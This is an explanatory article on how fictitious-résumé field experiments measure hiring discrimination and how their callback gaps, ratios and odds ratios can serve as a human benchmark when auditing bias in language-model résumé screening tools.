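# Résumé field experiments as a benchmark for judging bias in AI hiring tools

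## How fictitious résumés measure discrimination, and why AI is compared with them

A correspondence experiment is a field experiment in which researchers send employers fictitious written applications and count the positive replies. The researchers randomly vary a signal of group membership, most often the applicant's name, and compare the replies to each kind of application. Social scientists have run these experiments since at least 1970, at first mainly in the United Kingdom, to test whether employers treat applicants differently by race, sex or other traits. More recently, employers have begun using language models to sort applications, and researchers now test the models in a similar way. In these tests, called model audits, a language model judges applications that differ only in the signal, and researchers record which ones it accepts.

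Suppose an audit shows that a screening tool accepts applicants with men's names two percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with women's names. A company thinking of buying the tool, a regulator deciding whether to permit it, and a developer who could work another month to shrink the gap all need to know whether two points is a lot. That depends partly on how many applicants the tool accepts. Two points is a quarter of the average applicant's chance if the tool accepts 8% of applicants, but only a thirtieth if it accepts 60%. It also depends on how biased the people who would otherwise read the résumés are. Correspondence experiments measure that bias in real hiring, so researchers use them as a human benchmark for the models.

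### The design, step by step

The standard example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan. They ran their experiment in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002.

1. They looked for real vacancies. Each week they went through the Sunday job ads in *The Boston Globe* and *The Chicago Tribune* for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service work, and dropped any ad that asked applicants to phone or turn up in person.
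2. They built a bank of résumés. The raw material was résumés that real job seekers had posted online more than six months earlier. The researchers removed names and contact details, then moved each résumé to the other city by swapping in local schools and employers, so that nobody in Boston would come across a real Bostonian's career. They also sorted the bank into higher and lower quality, before any name went on.
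3. They chose names that would signal race. Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 showed which first names were much more common among White babies than Black babies, or the reverse. For each candidate name the researchers then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with it. Maurice and Jerome failed this check: the birth records marked them as distinctively Black, but many people did not hear them that way. The fictitious applicants ended up with names like Emily Walsh, Greg Baker, Lakisha Washington and Jamal Jones.
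4. They assigned the names at random and sent the applications, mostly by fax. An ad usually got four résumés, two of higher and two of lower quality, and chance decided which one in each pair carried a Black-sounding name. Chance also picked the postal address, the font and the layout.
5. They counted callbacks, meaning phone or e-mail replies inviting the applicant to interview. Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own phone number and voice mailbox, which helped the researchers match each message to the right résumé.

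Ordinary survey data contain much less information about applicants than an employer sees. If Black workers get fewer interviews than White workers with the same schooling, employers may be reacting to race, or to something on the résumé that the survey didn't record. Résumé experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning White-sounding and Black-sounding names to the same résumés, so that nothing else can differ systematically between the groups. A difference in callbacks too large to be chance must then come from the name. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, résumés with White names listed 7.86 years of experience on average and those with Black names 7.83, and 72% of each group listed a college degree.

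The difference in callbacks is, strictly speaking, a response to names and not to race itself. A name might also suggest social class. The researchers tested for this using the mother's education on birth certificates, and found little relationship between a name's social background and its callback rate. Some employers may have overlooked the name or not read it as intended, which would make the measured difference too small. Many Black applicants also have names that don't signal race, so the result does not describe the average Black job seeker.

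The main alternative to fictitious résumés is the in-person audit, in which matched, trained people apply for the same jobs. Its great advantage is that researchers can also observe interviews and offers. But people are hard to match. Even when researchers pair testers on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle and coach them for days, an interviewer may still notice differences between them. The testers also know what the study is about, and may unintentionally behave in ways that produce the result they expect. Testers are expensive too, so these studies use few pairs, and one badly matched pair can drive the result. An applicant who exists only on paper has no demeanor to match and no expectations about the study, and sending another résumé costs very little. But callbacks are a cruder outcome, and Bertrand and Mullainathan could not convert their callback rates into differences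 in jobs or wages.

### What happened in Boston and Chicago

The researchers sent 4,870 résumés to just over 1,300 ads. Résumés with White-sounding names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. The callback gap, one group's rate minus the other's, was 3.2 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names. The callback ratio, one rate divided by the other, was 1.50, so the study is often summarised as finding that White-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks.

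An applicant with a White name could expect one callback for about every 10 applications, and an applicant with a Black name one for about every 15. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that an extra year of work experience raised the chance of a callback by about 0.4 percentage points, so a White name raised it by as much as roughly eight more years of experience. The ratio of White to Black callback rates was almost the same in Chicago (1.49) and Boston (1.50), although Boston employers replied more often overall, and it did not differ detectably between types of job.

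The 50% does not measure the share of employers who discriminate. For 83% of the ads, no applicant got a callback. Employers favoured the White-named applicants in 8.4% of ads and the Black-named applicants in 3.5%. The four résumés sent to each employer differed in content as well as in name, so some of the cases in both directions must be due to luck or a preference for one work history over another. The evidence of discrimination is the difference between the two figures, which is far too large to be chance.

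The experiment also produced the often-repeated result that better credentials help Black applicants less than White applicants. When the researchers sorted the résumés by their own judgment of quality, higher quality raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. When they instead used a statistical model of which features attract callbacks, the rate rose from 7.2% to 13.6% for White names and from 5.4% to 8.6% for Black names. White applicants gained more under both methods, but the stronger claim that better credentials barely help Black applicants depends on the first, subjective sorting.

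### Identical applicants, real applicants and the labour market

A correspondence experiment measures unequal treatment of identical applicants. People also use "bias" for at least two other quantities, and mixing them up causes much of the confusion about hiring tools.

A difference in selection rates among real applicants measures something other than what a correspondence experiment measures. To find it, an employer takes everyone who applied last year and works out what share of the men and what share of the women got an interview, but those men and women may have different qualifications. A warehouse might interview everyone with a forklift licence and nobody else. If 40% of the men who apply hold a licence and 20% of the women do, men's selection rate is twice women's, yet the warehouse would treat a man and a woman with the same résumé in the same way. An employer who marks women down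 may also show equal selection rates, if the women who apply are better qualified than the men. Whether the warehouse needs licensed applicants is a fair question, but a correspondence experiment can't be used to test this, because both fictitious applicants would have the licence.

The other quantity is the labour-market gap, an observed difference between groups in employment, pay or occupation, whatever its causes. Bertrand and Mullainathan began from one such gap. In figures from 1998, Black Americans were twice as likely as White Americans to be unemployed, and those with jobs earned nearly 25% less. Some people at the time blamed employers. Others thought that unequal treatment was a thing of the past and that the gap reflected differences in skills, and many of them believed affirmative action had led employers to favour Black candidates. Because the figures were compatible with all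 of these views, the economists ran an experiment. In their results, industries with larger racial gaps in wages did not have larger racial gaps in callbacks, which suggests that the two quantities need not move together. This evidence is fairly weak, though, because the callback gaps varied too little between industries to show a clear pattern.

A gap in a hiring tool's pass rates may be similar in size to a callback gap from a résumé experiment but measure something different. Suppose a vendor reports that its tool passed 33% of the men and 30% of the women who applied last quarter. The difference is about the size of the callback gap in the Boston and Chicago experiment. But the vendor's figure combines the tool's treatment of applicants with differences between the applicants, which the experiment removed by design.

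### What a language model does with a résumé

A large language model, or LLM, is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to follow instructions. An employer or software vendor can screen applicants by sending an LLM a job description, the text of one or more résumés and an instruction, such as to score each applicant from 1 to 10 or name the better of two. The model generates an answer, and the hiring software acts on it or passes it to a recruiter. Unless someone removes the applicant's name first, the model receives it along with the work history, and either can affect the answer.

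In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many government agencies and smaller companies use unmodified general-purpose models rather than specialised products, though they add that business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to get. They also define how a screener should compare two applicants. If one applicant has every relevant qualification that the other has, plus at least one more, the screener should pick that applicant. If the two have the same relevant qualifications, it should decline to choose. Many real systems can't decline, and a system that must choose should pick each of the two demographic groups being compared about half the time over many equally qualified pairs.

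The rule for equal pairs is close to the logic of the correspondence experiment: hold the qualifications fixed, vary the name, and see whether the decision changes. Castleman and colleagues call the share of equal pairs that a group wins its "selection rate", but it measures unequal treatment, and has nothing to do with selection rates among real applicants. (In their own tests some models favoured Black and female candidates in certain occupations.)

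A model is easier to test than an employer in one respect, because a researcher can give it the same résumé twice, changing only the name. If the two submissions are made in separate sessions, the first answer can't affect the second. A recruiter would notice the duplicate, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send different résumés and rely on chance to even out the differences over thousands of applications.

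Estimates of how common AI screening is vary widely. SHRM, a US association of human-resources professionals, surveyed more than 1,700 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 27% said their organisations used AI in recruiting. SHRM lists screening and matching résumés among the most common uses but doesn't give a separate figure for them. The survey is unweighted, so it doesn't represent all American employers. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers receive more applications, so the share of applicants screened by AI is probably higher than the share of organisations that screen with it.

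Other estimates are higher. In *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, Bramwell reported that 35% of 1,000 hiring managers polled for Resume Genius, a company in the résumé business, said their companies used AI to screen or rank applications. Castleman and colleagues repeat a claim that roughly 90% of employers "allegedly" use AI tools to filter and rank candidates. The 90% figure is hard to reconcile with a nationally representative survey by the US Census Bureau. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Bureau working paper based on that survey, reports that only 18% of firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. The 90% figure may describe only big companies or include older filtering software.

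How much weight employers give the model's answer matters as much as how many of them ask for one. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, took evidence from more than 30 employers. Its *Recruitment rewired* (2026) concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The employers had volunteered, so this can't show how common the practice is. But where it happens, the model's yes or no replaces the recruiter's decision whether to call an applicant, which is what a correspondence experiment measures.

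Castleman and colleagues object to using human decision-makers as the benchmark, because people are biased and often wrong, which makes them a poor standard for a valid decision. That seems right as a point about what good screening looks like, and a tool could do better than the average recruiter and still be unacceptable. But the company with the two-point gap still has to consider a narrower question, which the human benchmark can help answer: whether the tool would treat its applicants more equally than the people who read résumés now do.

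## Turning callbacks into a measure of bias

Suppose the company with the two-point gap tested its tool on 1,000 pairs of résumés, identical except that one carried a man's name and the other a woman's. The tool accepted both applicants in 70 pairs, only the man in 35, only the woman in 15, and neither in 880. The callback rate was therefore 10.5% for men and 8.5% for women. Researchers summarise results like these in several ways, and a tool can look more or less biased than a human recruiter depending on which one they use.

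### Four measures from one test

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the callback rates of the two groups. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the applicant from group 1 got a callback, and $c$ the number in which only the applicant from group 2 did.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Callback gap | $p_1 - p_2$ | 2.0 points in favour of men |
| Callback ratio | $p_1 / p_2$ | 1.24 |
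| Odds ratio | $\dfrac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)}$ | 1.26 |
| Net count of discordant pairs | $b - c$ | 20 pairs in favour of men |

The gap is the easiest of these measures to turn into consequences, such as women losing 20 callbacks for every 1,000 applications they send. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) used the gap for most of their analysis in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* because it shows the total number of contacts lost.

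The ratio is closer to what an applicant experiences. A woman would have to send 24% more applications than a man to expect the same number of callbacks. Men getting 24% more callbacks than women is the same result as women getting 19% fewer than men, so it is worth checking which group is on the bottom. Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021), in *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, put the minority group on top when they pooled 306 experiments, and took logarithms first. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equal biases in opposite directions, but they average 1.25, whereas their logarithms average zero. The standard error of the log ratio is

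$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{x_1}+\frac{1}{x_2}-\frac{1}{n_1}-\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the numbers of callbacks and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of applications. When callbacks are rare, their number limits the precision far more than the number of applications does. Bertrand and Mullainathan got only about 235 callbacks for White names and 157 for Black names, so by this formula their ratio of 1.50 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 1.8.

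The odds of a callback are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one. When callbacks are rare, the odds ratio is close to the callback ratio, as in the example. When they are common, the odds ratio can be much further from 1 than the callback ratio. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applications with Black and White names. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, called back 91% of applicants, with a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. Its odds ratio was about 1.3, but its callback ratio was only 1.02, meaning that applicants with White names got about 2% more callbacks, not 30% more.

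A ratio of callback rates can make a gap look trivial when a ratio of rejection rates makes it look substantial. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, rejected about 8% of White-named applicants and 10% of Black-named ones, which means it accepted about 92% and 90%. The odds ratio avoids this problem because switching from acceptances to rejections just gives its reciprocal.

### What a net gap hides

Pairs in which the tool accepted both applicants add equally to both callback rates, so they cancel out of the difference. With $n$ pairs,

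$$p_1 - p_2 = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

The callback gap is the rate of decisions favouring one group minus the rate favouring the other. Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, define net gender bias the same way, comparing the decision an employer would make about an applicant described as a woman with the decision about the same applicant described as a man.

Another tool might accept both applicants in 5 pairs, only the man in 100 and only the woman in 80. Its callback rates are again 10.5% and 8.5%, so the gap, ratio, odds ratio and net count stay the same, even though the name changed 180 decisions instead of 50.

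A model that looks fairer when judged only by the gap in callback rates can still treat more pairs of applicants differently. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Google's Gemma-4-31B favoured Black names by 0.67 points, while OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b favoured them by only 0.16, too little to distinguish from chance. But GPT-oss-120b treated the two applicants differently in 2,803 pairs, compared with 547 for Gemma. GPT-oss-120b called back only about 13% of applicants, so it would have rejected more than 40% of those it accepted if they had had the other name in their pair.

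Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, because any change to the text might tip a model's answer on a borderline applicant. An auditor could check by submitting pairs of résumés with two different White names and counting how often the answer changed. If it changed as often as it did for pairs whose names differed by race, the model would be erratic rather than racially biased, though it would still be turning some applicants away arbitrarily.

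Field experiments send each employer different résumés, so they don't yield a count of discordant pairs in this strict sense. Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, recovered part of the information from experiments that sent several applications to each job. For some jobs, employers received two applications with White names and two with Black names, and called back exactly two of the four. If names made no difference, on average four in six of these employers would call back one applicant of each race, one in six would call back both White applicants, and one in six would call back both Black applicants. If both callbacks go to the same race more often than this, that is evidence of discrimination, and the size of the excess puts a lower limit on the share of jobs where employers discriminate.

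The lower limits on the share of jobs with discrimination can be much larger than the net gap in callbacks. In an experiment in Mexico City, 13.8% of women and 10.8% of men got callbacks, a gap of 3 points in favour of women. Kline and Walters calculated that employers discriminated against men in at least 19% of the jobs and against women in at least 9%. In the Boston and Chicago data, they found discrimination against Black names in at least 13% of jobs. The minimum for White names was zero, so chance could account for all the ads in which Black-named applicants did better.

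### Separating a gap from chance

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. If names made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either applicant, like the toss of a fair coin. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

The numerator is the squared difference between $b$ and $c$, with a small correction because both are whole numbers. The denominator is the variance that coin tosses would produce. Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. The tool that split its discordant pairs 35 to 15 scores 7.2, while the one that split them 100 to 80 scores 2.0. Both tools have the same gap, but only the first tool's is hard to attribute to chance. GPT-3.5-turbo split its pairs 953 to 443 and scores 186.

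The test treats every pair as separate evidence, but applications to the same vacancy are often related. An employer who has already filled the job will ignore all of them. Gao and colleagues used each job posting for four pairs, so an odd phrase in a posting could tilt all four decisions the same way. Researchers therefore cluster errors by vacancy, treating the vacancy rather than the application as the independent unit. Gao and colleagues did this by drawing 6,006 postings at random with replacement, recalculating the gap, and repeating this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for GPT-3.5-turbo ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points, which is the same interval the pair counts give without clustering.

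Clustering can narrow the margin of error. Treating the 83,643 applications in the large-employer experiment as independent would give the racial gap a standard error of about 0.30 percentage points, but clustering them by job gave 0.17. Kline and colleagues sent each job Black-named and White-named applications in pairs, so differences in how likely employers were to reply in general affected both groups alike and canceled out.

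### Why the same bias produces different gaps

In the threshold model, an employer or tool gives each applicant a score and calls back everyone whose score passes a bar. Bias raises the scores of one group by a fixed amount, $\delta$. Suppose that without this help the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the bar is at $t$. Then

$$p_2 = 1-\Phi(t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_1 = 1-\Phi(t-\delta)$$

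where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The bias changes the outcome only for applicants who would otherwise have fallen short by less than $\delta$. When the bar is near the middle of the distribution, many applicants are in that position. When it is far out in the tail, very few are.

Here is what happens if bias raises one group's scores by 0.1 standard deviations:

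| Callback rate without the shift | Rate with the shift | Callback gap | Callback ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.0% | 4.0 points | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 10% | 11.9% | 1.9 points | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| 2% | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.27 | 1.28 |

The bias is the same in every row. As the base rate falls, the gap shrinks to an eighth of its size while the ratio grows. A company could shrink its tool's gap just by interviewing fewer people. The odds ratio changes least, and it wouldn't change at all if the scores followed a logistic distribution, which is similar to a normal distribution but has fatter tails.

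There is some evidence that gaps follow this pattern in practice. Kline and Walters point out that an employer who calls back almost nobody has little opportunity to discriminate, and in the Boston and Chicago data they found larger racial gaps at jobs with higher White callback rates. Kline and colleagues found the same across 103 large companies when they measured gaps in percentage points, with a correlation of 0.40. When they measured gaps in log odds or log proportions, the correlation nearly vanished, though those estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

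The model can also be used in reverse, to calculate the shift from two published callback rates as $\delta = \Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)$. This is the best of the measures for comparing employers with different base rates, but it depends on assumptions that callback rates alone can't test. The two groups' scores must vary equally widely, and a well-known objection to résumé experiments concerns this assumption. The model also gives every member of a group the same shift, whereas Kline and Walters found that discrimination was slight in most jobs and heavy in a few. For a whole labour market, $\delta$ is therefore a convenient common unit, but it doesn't describe what the typical employer does.

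### Two experiments on every measure

In the newspaper experiment, the callback rates were 9.65% for White names and 6.45% for Black names. The later experiment sent about 84,000 applications to 108 of the largest American employers. Kline and colleagues reported callback rates of 25.1% for White names and 23.0% for Black names, with a gap of 2.0 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. The last column of the table below shows how many times larger the bias was in the newspaper experiment. For the two ratios, it compares how far they exceed 1.

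| Measure (White relative to Black names) | Newspaper ads | Large employers | Times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback gap | 3.2 points | 2.0 points | 1.6 |
| Net discordant pairs per 1,000 pairs | 32 | 20 | 1.6 |
| Callback ratio | 1.50 | 1.09 | 5.4 |
| Odds ratio | 1.55 | 1.12 | 4.5 |
| Shift in score | 0.22 standard deviations | 0.07 standard deviations | about 3 |

All five rows come from the same four callback rates. Those rates could be used to argue that little had changed, by quoting the gap, or that discrimination had collapsed, by quoting the ratio. Kline and colleagues attribute their small proportional gap to a high overall contact rate combined with a gap in points similar to those in other recent studies. The arithmetic is correct, but I don't think it shows similar bias. If the large employers had applied the newspaper advertisers' shift of 0.22 standard deviations, a Black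 callback rate of 23% would have corresponded to a White rate of about 30%, a gap of 7 points instead of 2.

Kline, Rose and Walters changed measures between papers. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) ranks individual companies by bias using the logarithm of the callback ratio, to limit the influence of differing base rates. It leaves out companies that called back fewer than 3% of applicants, because ratios are unreliable at such low rates. The choice of measure made little difference within the experiment, since the companies with the largest gaps in percentage points mostly had the largest proportional gaps too. It matters much more when base rates are far apart, as they often are between employers and models.

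Whether GPT-3.5-turbo looks more biased than the large employers depends on the measure. Its callback gap is almost the same as theirs, at 2.12 percentage points compared with 2.0. Its callback ratio is 1.02 compared with their 1.09, which makes it look less biased. But it accepted 91% of applicants, and that far from the middle of the distribution, its gap corresponds to a shift of about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly twice theirs. Auditors who publish only a model's gap can't settle which comparison is right. If they publish both groups' callback rates, readers can at least calculate the other two measures.

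### Ratings and forced choices

Many audits never produce a callback. *FAIRE* (2025), for example, has models either score each résumé separately or rank résumés in batches of five. To calculate a callback gap from these scores or rankings, an auditor needs a selection rule, such as advancing everyone who scores above 70 or the ten highest scorers.

Suppose a tool rates men 72.0 on average and women 71.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, and scores in each group have a standard deviation of 10. If the employer interviews everyone above 70, the callback gap is 2.0 percentage points in favour of men. With a cutoff of 90, it is 0.4 points. If the standard deviation were 2 instead, the cutoff of 70 would produce a gap of 6.8 points. If every applicant scored above 70, that cutoff would produce no gap, even though the average ratings still differed by half a point.

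Some audits use a fixed rule to turn scores into a shortlist, and the results depend heavily on that rule. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a model scores 41 versions of the same résumé from 1 to 100, and only the versions that tie for the highest score make the shortlist. A version that scores one point below the top is therefore excluded, although an employer with a cutoff of 70 might have interviewed all 41.

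*JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had models score male, female and neutral versions of 300 real résumés from 0 to 10, and assumed that the higher-ranked of the man and the woman got the job. It then calculated an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The American four-fifths rule sets a threshold of 0.8 for this ratio. *JobFair*'s formula counts a tie as a success for both. If the woman scored higher on 8 résumés out of 100, the man on 2, and the other 90 tied, men's impact ratio would be 92/98, or 0.94. It would be 0.89 if ties were settled by coin toss, and 0.25 if they were ignored.

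Forcing a model to pick one of two candidates can greatly exaggerate a small bias. The same shift of 0.1 standard deviations that raised a 10% callback rate by 1.9 points makes the favoured group win 53% of the time when the model compares two different applicants drawn at random from the pool. If the two résumés are identical and the model scores them without random error, the favoured group wins every time, because nothing else separates them. With a random error of 0.1 standard deviations in each score, it wins 76% of the time.

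A forced choice between two résumés always selects exactly half of the candidates. This fits an employer with two equally good finalists and one job, but not an employer screening hundreds of different applicants. In that larger pool, a 76% win rate between otherwise identical résumés could correspond to a callback gap of less than two percentage points.

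## Racial gaps in employers' callbacks, on average and across kinds of job

Kline and colleagues also found a callback gap of about two percentage points among large American employers. Gao and colleagues modelled their audit of language models on that experiment and compared their results with it. But the two-point average combines many companies with small gaps and a few with gaps of more than five points. A screening tool that matched the average would make callbacks more equal at some of these companies and less equal at others.

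### The experiment with 108 employers

Researchers had usually applied to whatever vacancies a newspaper or job board listed, which told them little about any one company. Kline and colleagues applied repeatedly to the same companies. They began with the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, and kept 108 employers that regularly posted entry-level jobs in many parts of the country on websites the researchers could use. Together these employed about 15 million people. The researchers planned to sample 125 vacancies from each employer, all in different counties, in five waves. The pandemic stopped the work from March to August 2020, and some hiring websites later became too hard to use, so only 72 employers were in all five waves.

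The researchers sent most vacancies eight applications, in pairs a day or two apart. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, drawn from about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex. The researchers also randomized the applicants' sex, age, schooling and work history. If an employer required a personality test, they filled in answers that would pass. They counted any attempt by the employer to contact the applicant by phone, e-mail or text message within 30 days as a callback.

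Black names reduced the chance of a callback by 2.1 percentage points after adjustment for other résumé details, and by 2.0 points without adjustment. Applicants with white names had a higher callback rate in 12 of the experiment's 13 months. Among names of the same race and sex, callback rates differed no more than chance would explain, which suggests that employers were responding to race and not to the social class a particular name might imply. The racial gap was 1.4 points larger among women than among men. Men and women had the same callback rate on average, while the rate for applicants over 40 was 0.6 points lower than for younger applicants.

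### A few companies account for much of the gap

Even if every company had the same true gap, the measured gaps would differ, because each company received at most about 1,000 applications. Kline and colleagues removed this noise by subtraction:

$$\text{variance of true gaps} \approx \text{variance of measured gaps} - \text{average squared standard error}$$

The standard deviation of companies' true gaps was 1.9 percentage points, almost as large as the average gap. Companies with large gaps in one wave tended to have large gaps in the others, and those with large gaps in one state tended to have them in other states.

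No company showed convincing evidence of favouring Black names. Most seemed to favour White names slightly, and a few did so heavily. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for 46% of the callbacks that Black applicants lost, while the fifth with the smallest gaps accounted for less than 5%.

The researchers labelled 23 companies as discriminating, using a cut-off at which no more than 5% of the labelled companies should be false alarms, so about one of the 23 may be there by mistake. These companies accounted for nearly 40% of the lost callbacks. The largest measured gap was 9.5 points, at a company in car sales and services. The most extreme result in any list is probably due partly to luck, so the researchers' best estimate of that company's true gap was 8.4 points.

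Discrimination was also fairly widespread inside these companies. The 23 companies discriminated against Black names in at least 20% of their jobs, compared with at least 7% of jobs in the whole experiment. The true shares could be much higher.

Industry explained a little over half of the variation between companies. These are the average estimated gaps, all in favour of White names, at the two ends of the range:

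| Industry | Companies | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Car dealers and services | 8 | 4.0 points |
| Restaurants and bars | 5 | 2.7 points |
| Clothing shops | 4 | 2.5 points |
| Freight and transport | 4 | 1.1 points |
| Banks and credit | 5 | 1.0 point |
| Engineering services | 2 | 0.9 points |

A screening tool with a two-point racial gap in callbacks would halve the gap at the average car dealer in the experiment and double it at the average bank, if it called back the same share of applicants as those employers did. Location mattered much less. The standard deviation between states was only 0.8 points, and it nearly vanished once the researchers accounted for which companies were hiring in each state.

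More profitable companies and federal contractors had smaller racial gaps. The strongest predictor was how centralised a company's hiring seemed to be, which the researchers judged from how many phone numbers it used to contact applicants. Companies that used fewer numbers had smaller gaps. This may be because a central office applies rules where a local manager would use personal judgment, but centralised companies may also differ from others in many other ways, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

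This "human" benchmark measures the whole process by which an employer decides whom to contact, and some of that process may have been automated. Of the 108 companies, 83 used an outside provider to host their hiring website, and such providers often advertise automated screening. The racial gap varied little between providers, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. The article reports this as 0.1% of the variation between companies, apparently because of an arithmetic error, since its own figures give about 10%. Even 10% is small, so screening software probably doesn't explain why some companies discriminated more than others.

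### The 1.6-point figure

Gao and colleagues attribute a smaller employers' gap to the same experiment, 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation, and observe that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points is larger. An average gap of 1.6 points does not appear in the main text of the 2022 article or in the abstract of the 2021 working paper, where Kline and colleagues already gave 2.1.

Two other quantities in the article are about that size, but neither is an average gap within employers. One is an estimate of the standard deviation between companies, calculated by comparing waves. The text gives it as 1.6 points and the table as 1.68. The other is the racial gap among men under 40 who listed no associate degree, club or pronouns. When Kline and colleagues allowed for company and job title, the average gap was 1.96 points.

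Such an adjustment is unlikely to change the gap much, because almost every vacancy received equal numbers of Black-named and White-named applications. The two-point gap already compares applicants to the same employer for the same job. The right figure to compare with GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12 points is therefore 2.0 or 2.1, not 1.6.

### Other experiments and the trend over time

Two other recent American experiments found gaps that were similar in percentage points but larger in proportion. *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* (Nunley, Pugh and colleagues, 2015) found a gap of 2.6 points, and *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2018) found one of 2.4. The table compares them with the newspaper experiment and the large employers. The shifts in score are calculated with the threshold model, using rounded callback rates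 for the two middle rows.

| Experiment | Gap in favour of White names | Callback ratio | Shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 3.2 points | 1.50 | 0.22 |
| Nunley and colleagues | 2.6 points | 1.17 | 0.10 |
| Agan and Starr | 2.4 points | 1.23 | 0.12 |
| Kline and colleagues | 2.0 points | 1.09 | 0.07 |

Quillian, Pager and colleagues (2017) pooled the American field experiments in a meta-analysis for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and found that White applicants typically receive 36% more callbacks than Black applicants. That is four times the proportional gap at the large employers. The large employers may discriminate less, and Kline and colleagues point to a Canadian experiment that also found less discrimination at larger firms. The large employers' high callback rate also shrinks the proportional gap, though the last column of the table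 suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

The choice between these benchmarks can determine whether a tool passes. A tool that gave White applicants 20% more callbacks than Black applicants would show a smaller gap than the typical American experiment but a much larger one than the large employers. The lower benchmark is the closer match for a Fortune 500-sized company hiring for entry-level jobs. A small firm has better reason to use the pooled benchmark, although its experiments cover many kinds of employer.

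Quillian and colleagues also found no clear trend in discrimination against Black applicants in the United States. *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination* (Lippens, 2025) reports that meta-analyses covering various groups and countries generally find that discrimination has neither eased nor worsened. These include an earlier one by Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, which covers age, disability and other grounds besides race. But discrimination against Latino applicants fell in the United States, and racial and ethnic discrimination fell in France and rose in the Netherlands. Still, there is little reason to discard an American benchmark for Black and White applicants just because it is ten or fifteen years old.

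### Unemployment

Discrimination could rise and fall over time even if its long-run trend is flat. Economists have long had a reason to expect such swings. An employer who turns down a qualified applicant may struggle to fill the job when workers are scarce but can easily find someone else when there are many applicants, so a prejudiced employer would discriminate more in a recession.

Lippens tested whether callback ratios were further from equal when unemployment was higher, using 3,418 estimates of discrimination from 283 correspondence experiments that covered more than 1.4 million applications. Lippens matched each experiment to the country's unemployment and vacancy rates at the time, and adjusted for the occupation, region, group and experimental design. In a separate analysis, Lippens examined whether discrimination changed around the start of periods when unemployment rose for at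 least two quarters in a row.

Discrimination rose with unemployment for racial and ethnic minorities in Western Europe and for older workers, but showed no systematic pattern for race or gender in North America. The large-employer experiment is consistent with the North American result. Callback rates rose sharply in its final wave, as American states lifted pandemic restrictions, but the racial gap did not change detectably, either in percentage points or in percentage terms.

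This evidence is weaker than that of a single résumé experiment because recessions are not randomly assigned. Researchers working in bad years may have tested different employers, and statistical adjustments remove only recorded differences. Lippens also predicts that ethnic discrimination in Western Europe would almost disappear if there were as many vacancies as job seekers. That prediction comes from a statistical model, not from observing such a market, so it deserves less confidence than the direction of the effect. A European company should still check when its benchmark data were collected, because employers tested during a slump may have been more biased than the recruiters its tool would replace today.

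### Why differences between jobs are hard to detect

Bertrand and Mullainathan detected no difference in the racial gap in callbacks across types of job, but their experiment would probably have detected only a very large one.

Let $s$ be the standard error of the gap in a whole experiment, and suppose the researcher splits the applications into two equal halves by type of job. Each half has half the data, so the standard error of its gap is $\sqrt{2}\,s$. The standard error of the difference between the two gaps is then

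$$\sqrt{(\sqrt{2}\,s)^2 + (\sqrt{2}\,s)^2} = 2s$$

In the newspaper experiment, $s$ was about 0.8 percentage points if the applications are treated as independent. The difference between the gaps in the two halves would have had to be about 3 points to be statistically significant, which is almost the size of the average gap. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the true gaps would have had to differ by about 4.4 points, for example 1.0 point in clerical jobs and 5.4 in sales. Splitting the jobs into more than two types makes differences even harder to detect.

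An experiment needs four times as many applications to detect a difference in the racial gap between two kinds of job as to detect an average gap of the same size. If the difference is half as large as the average gap, it needs sixteen times as many. Researchers can also divide jobs in many ways, and some divisions will produce a difference by chance. A small study that reports a statistically significant difference between occupations has probably overestimated it.

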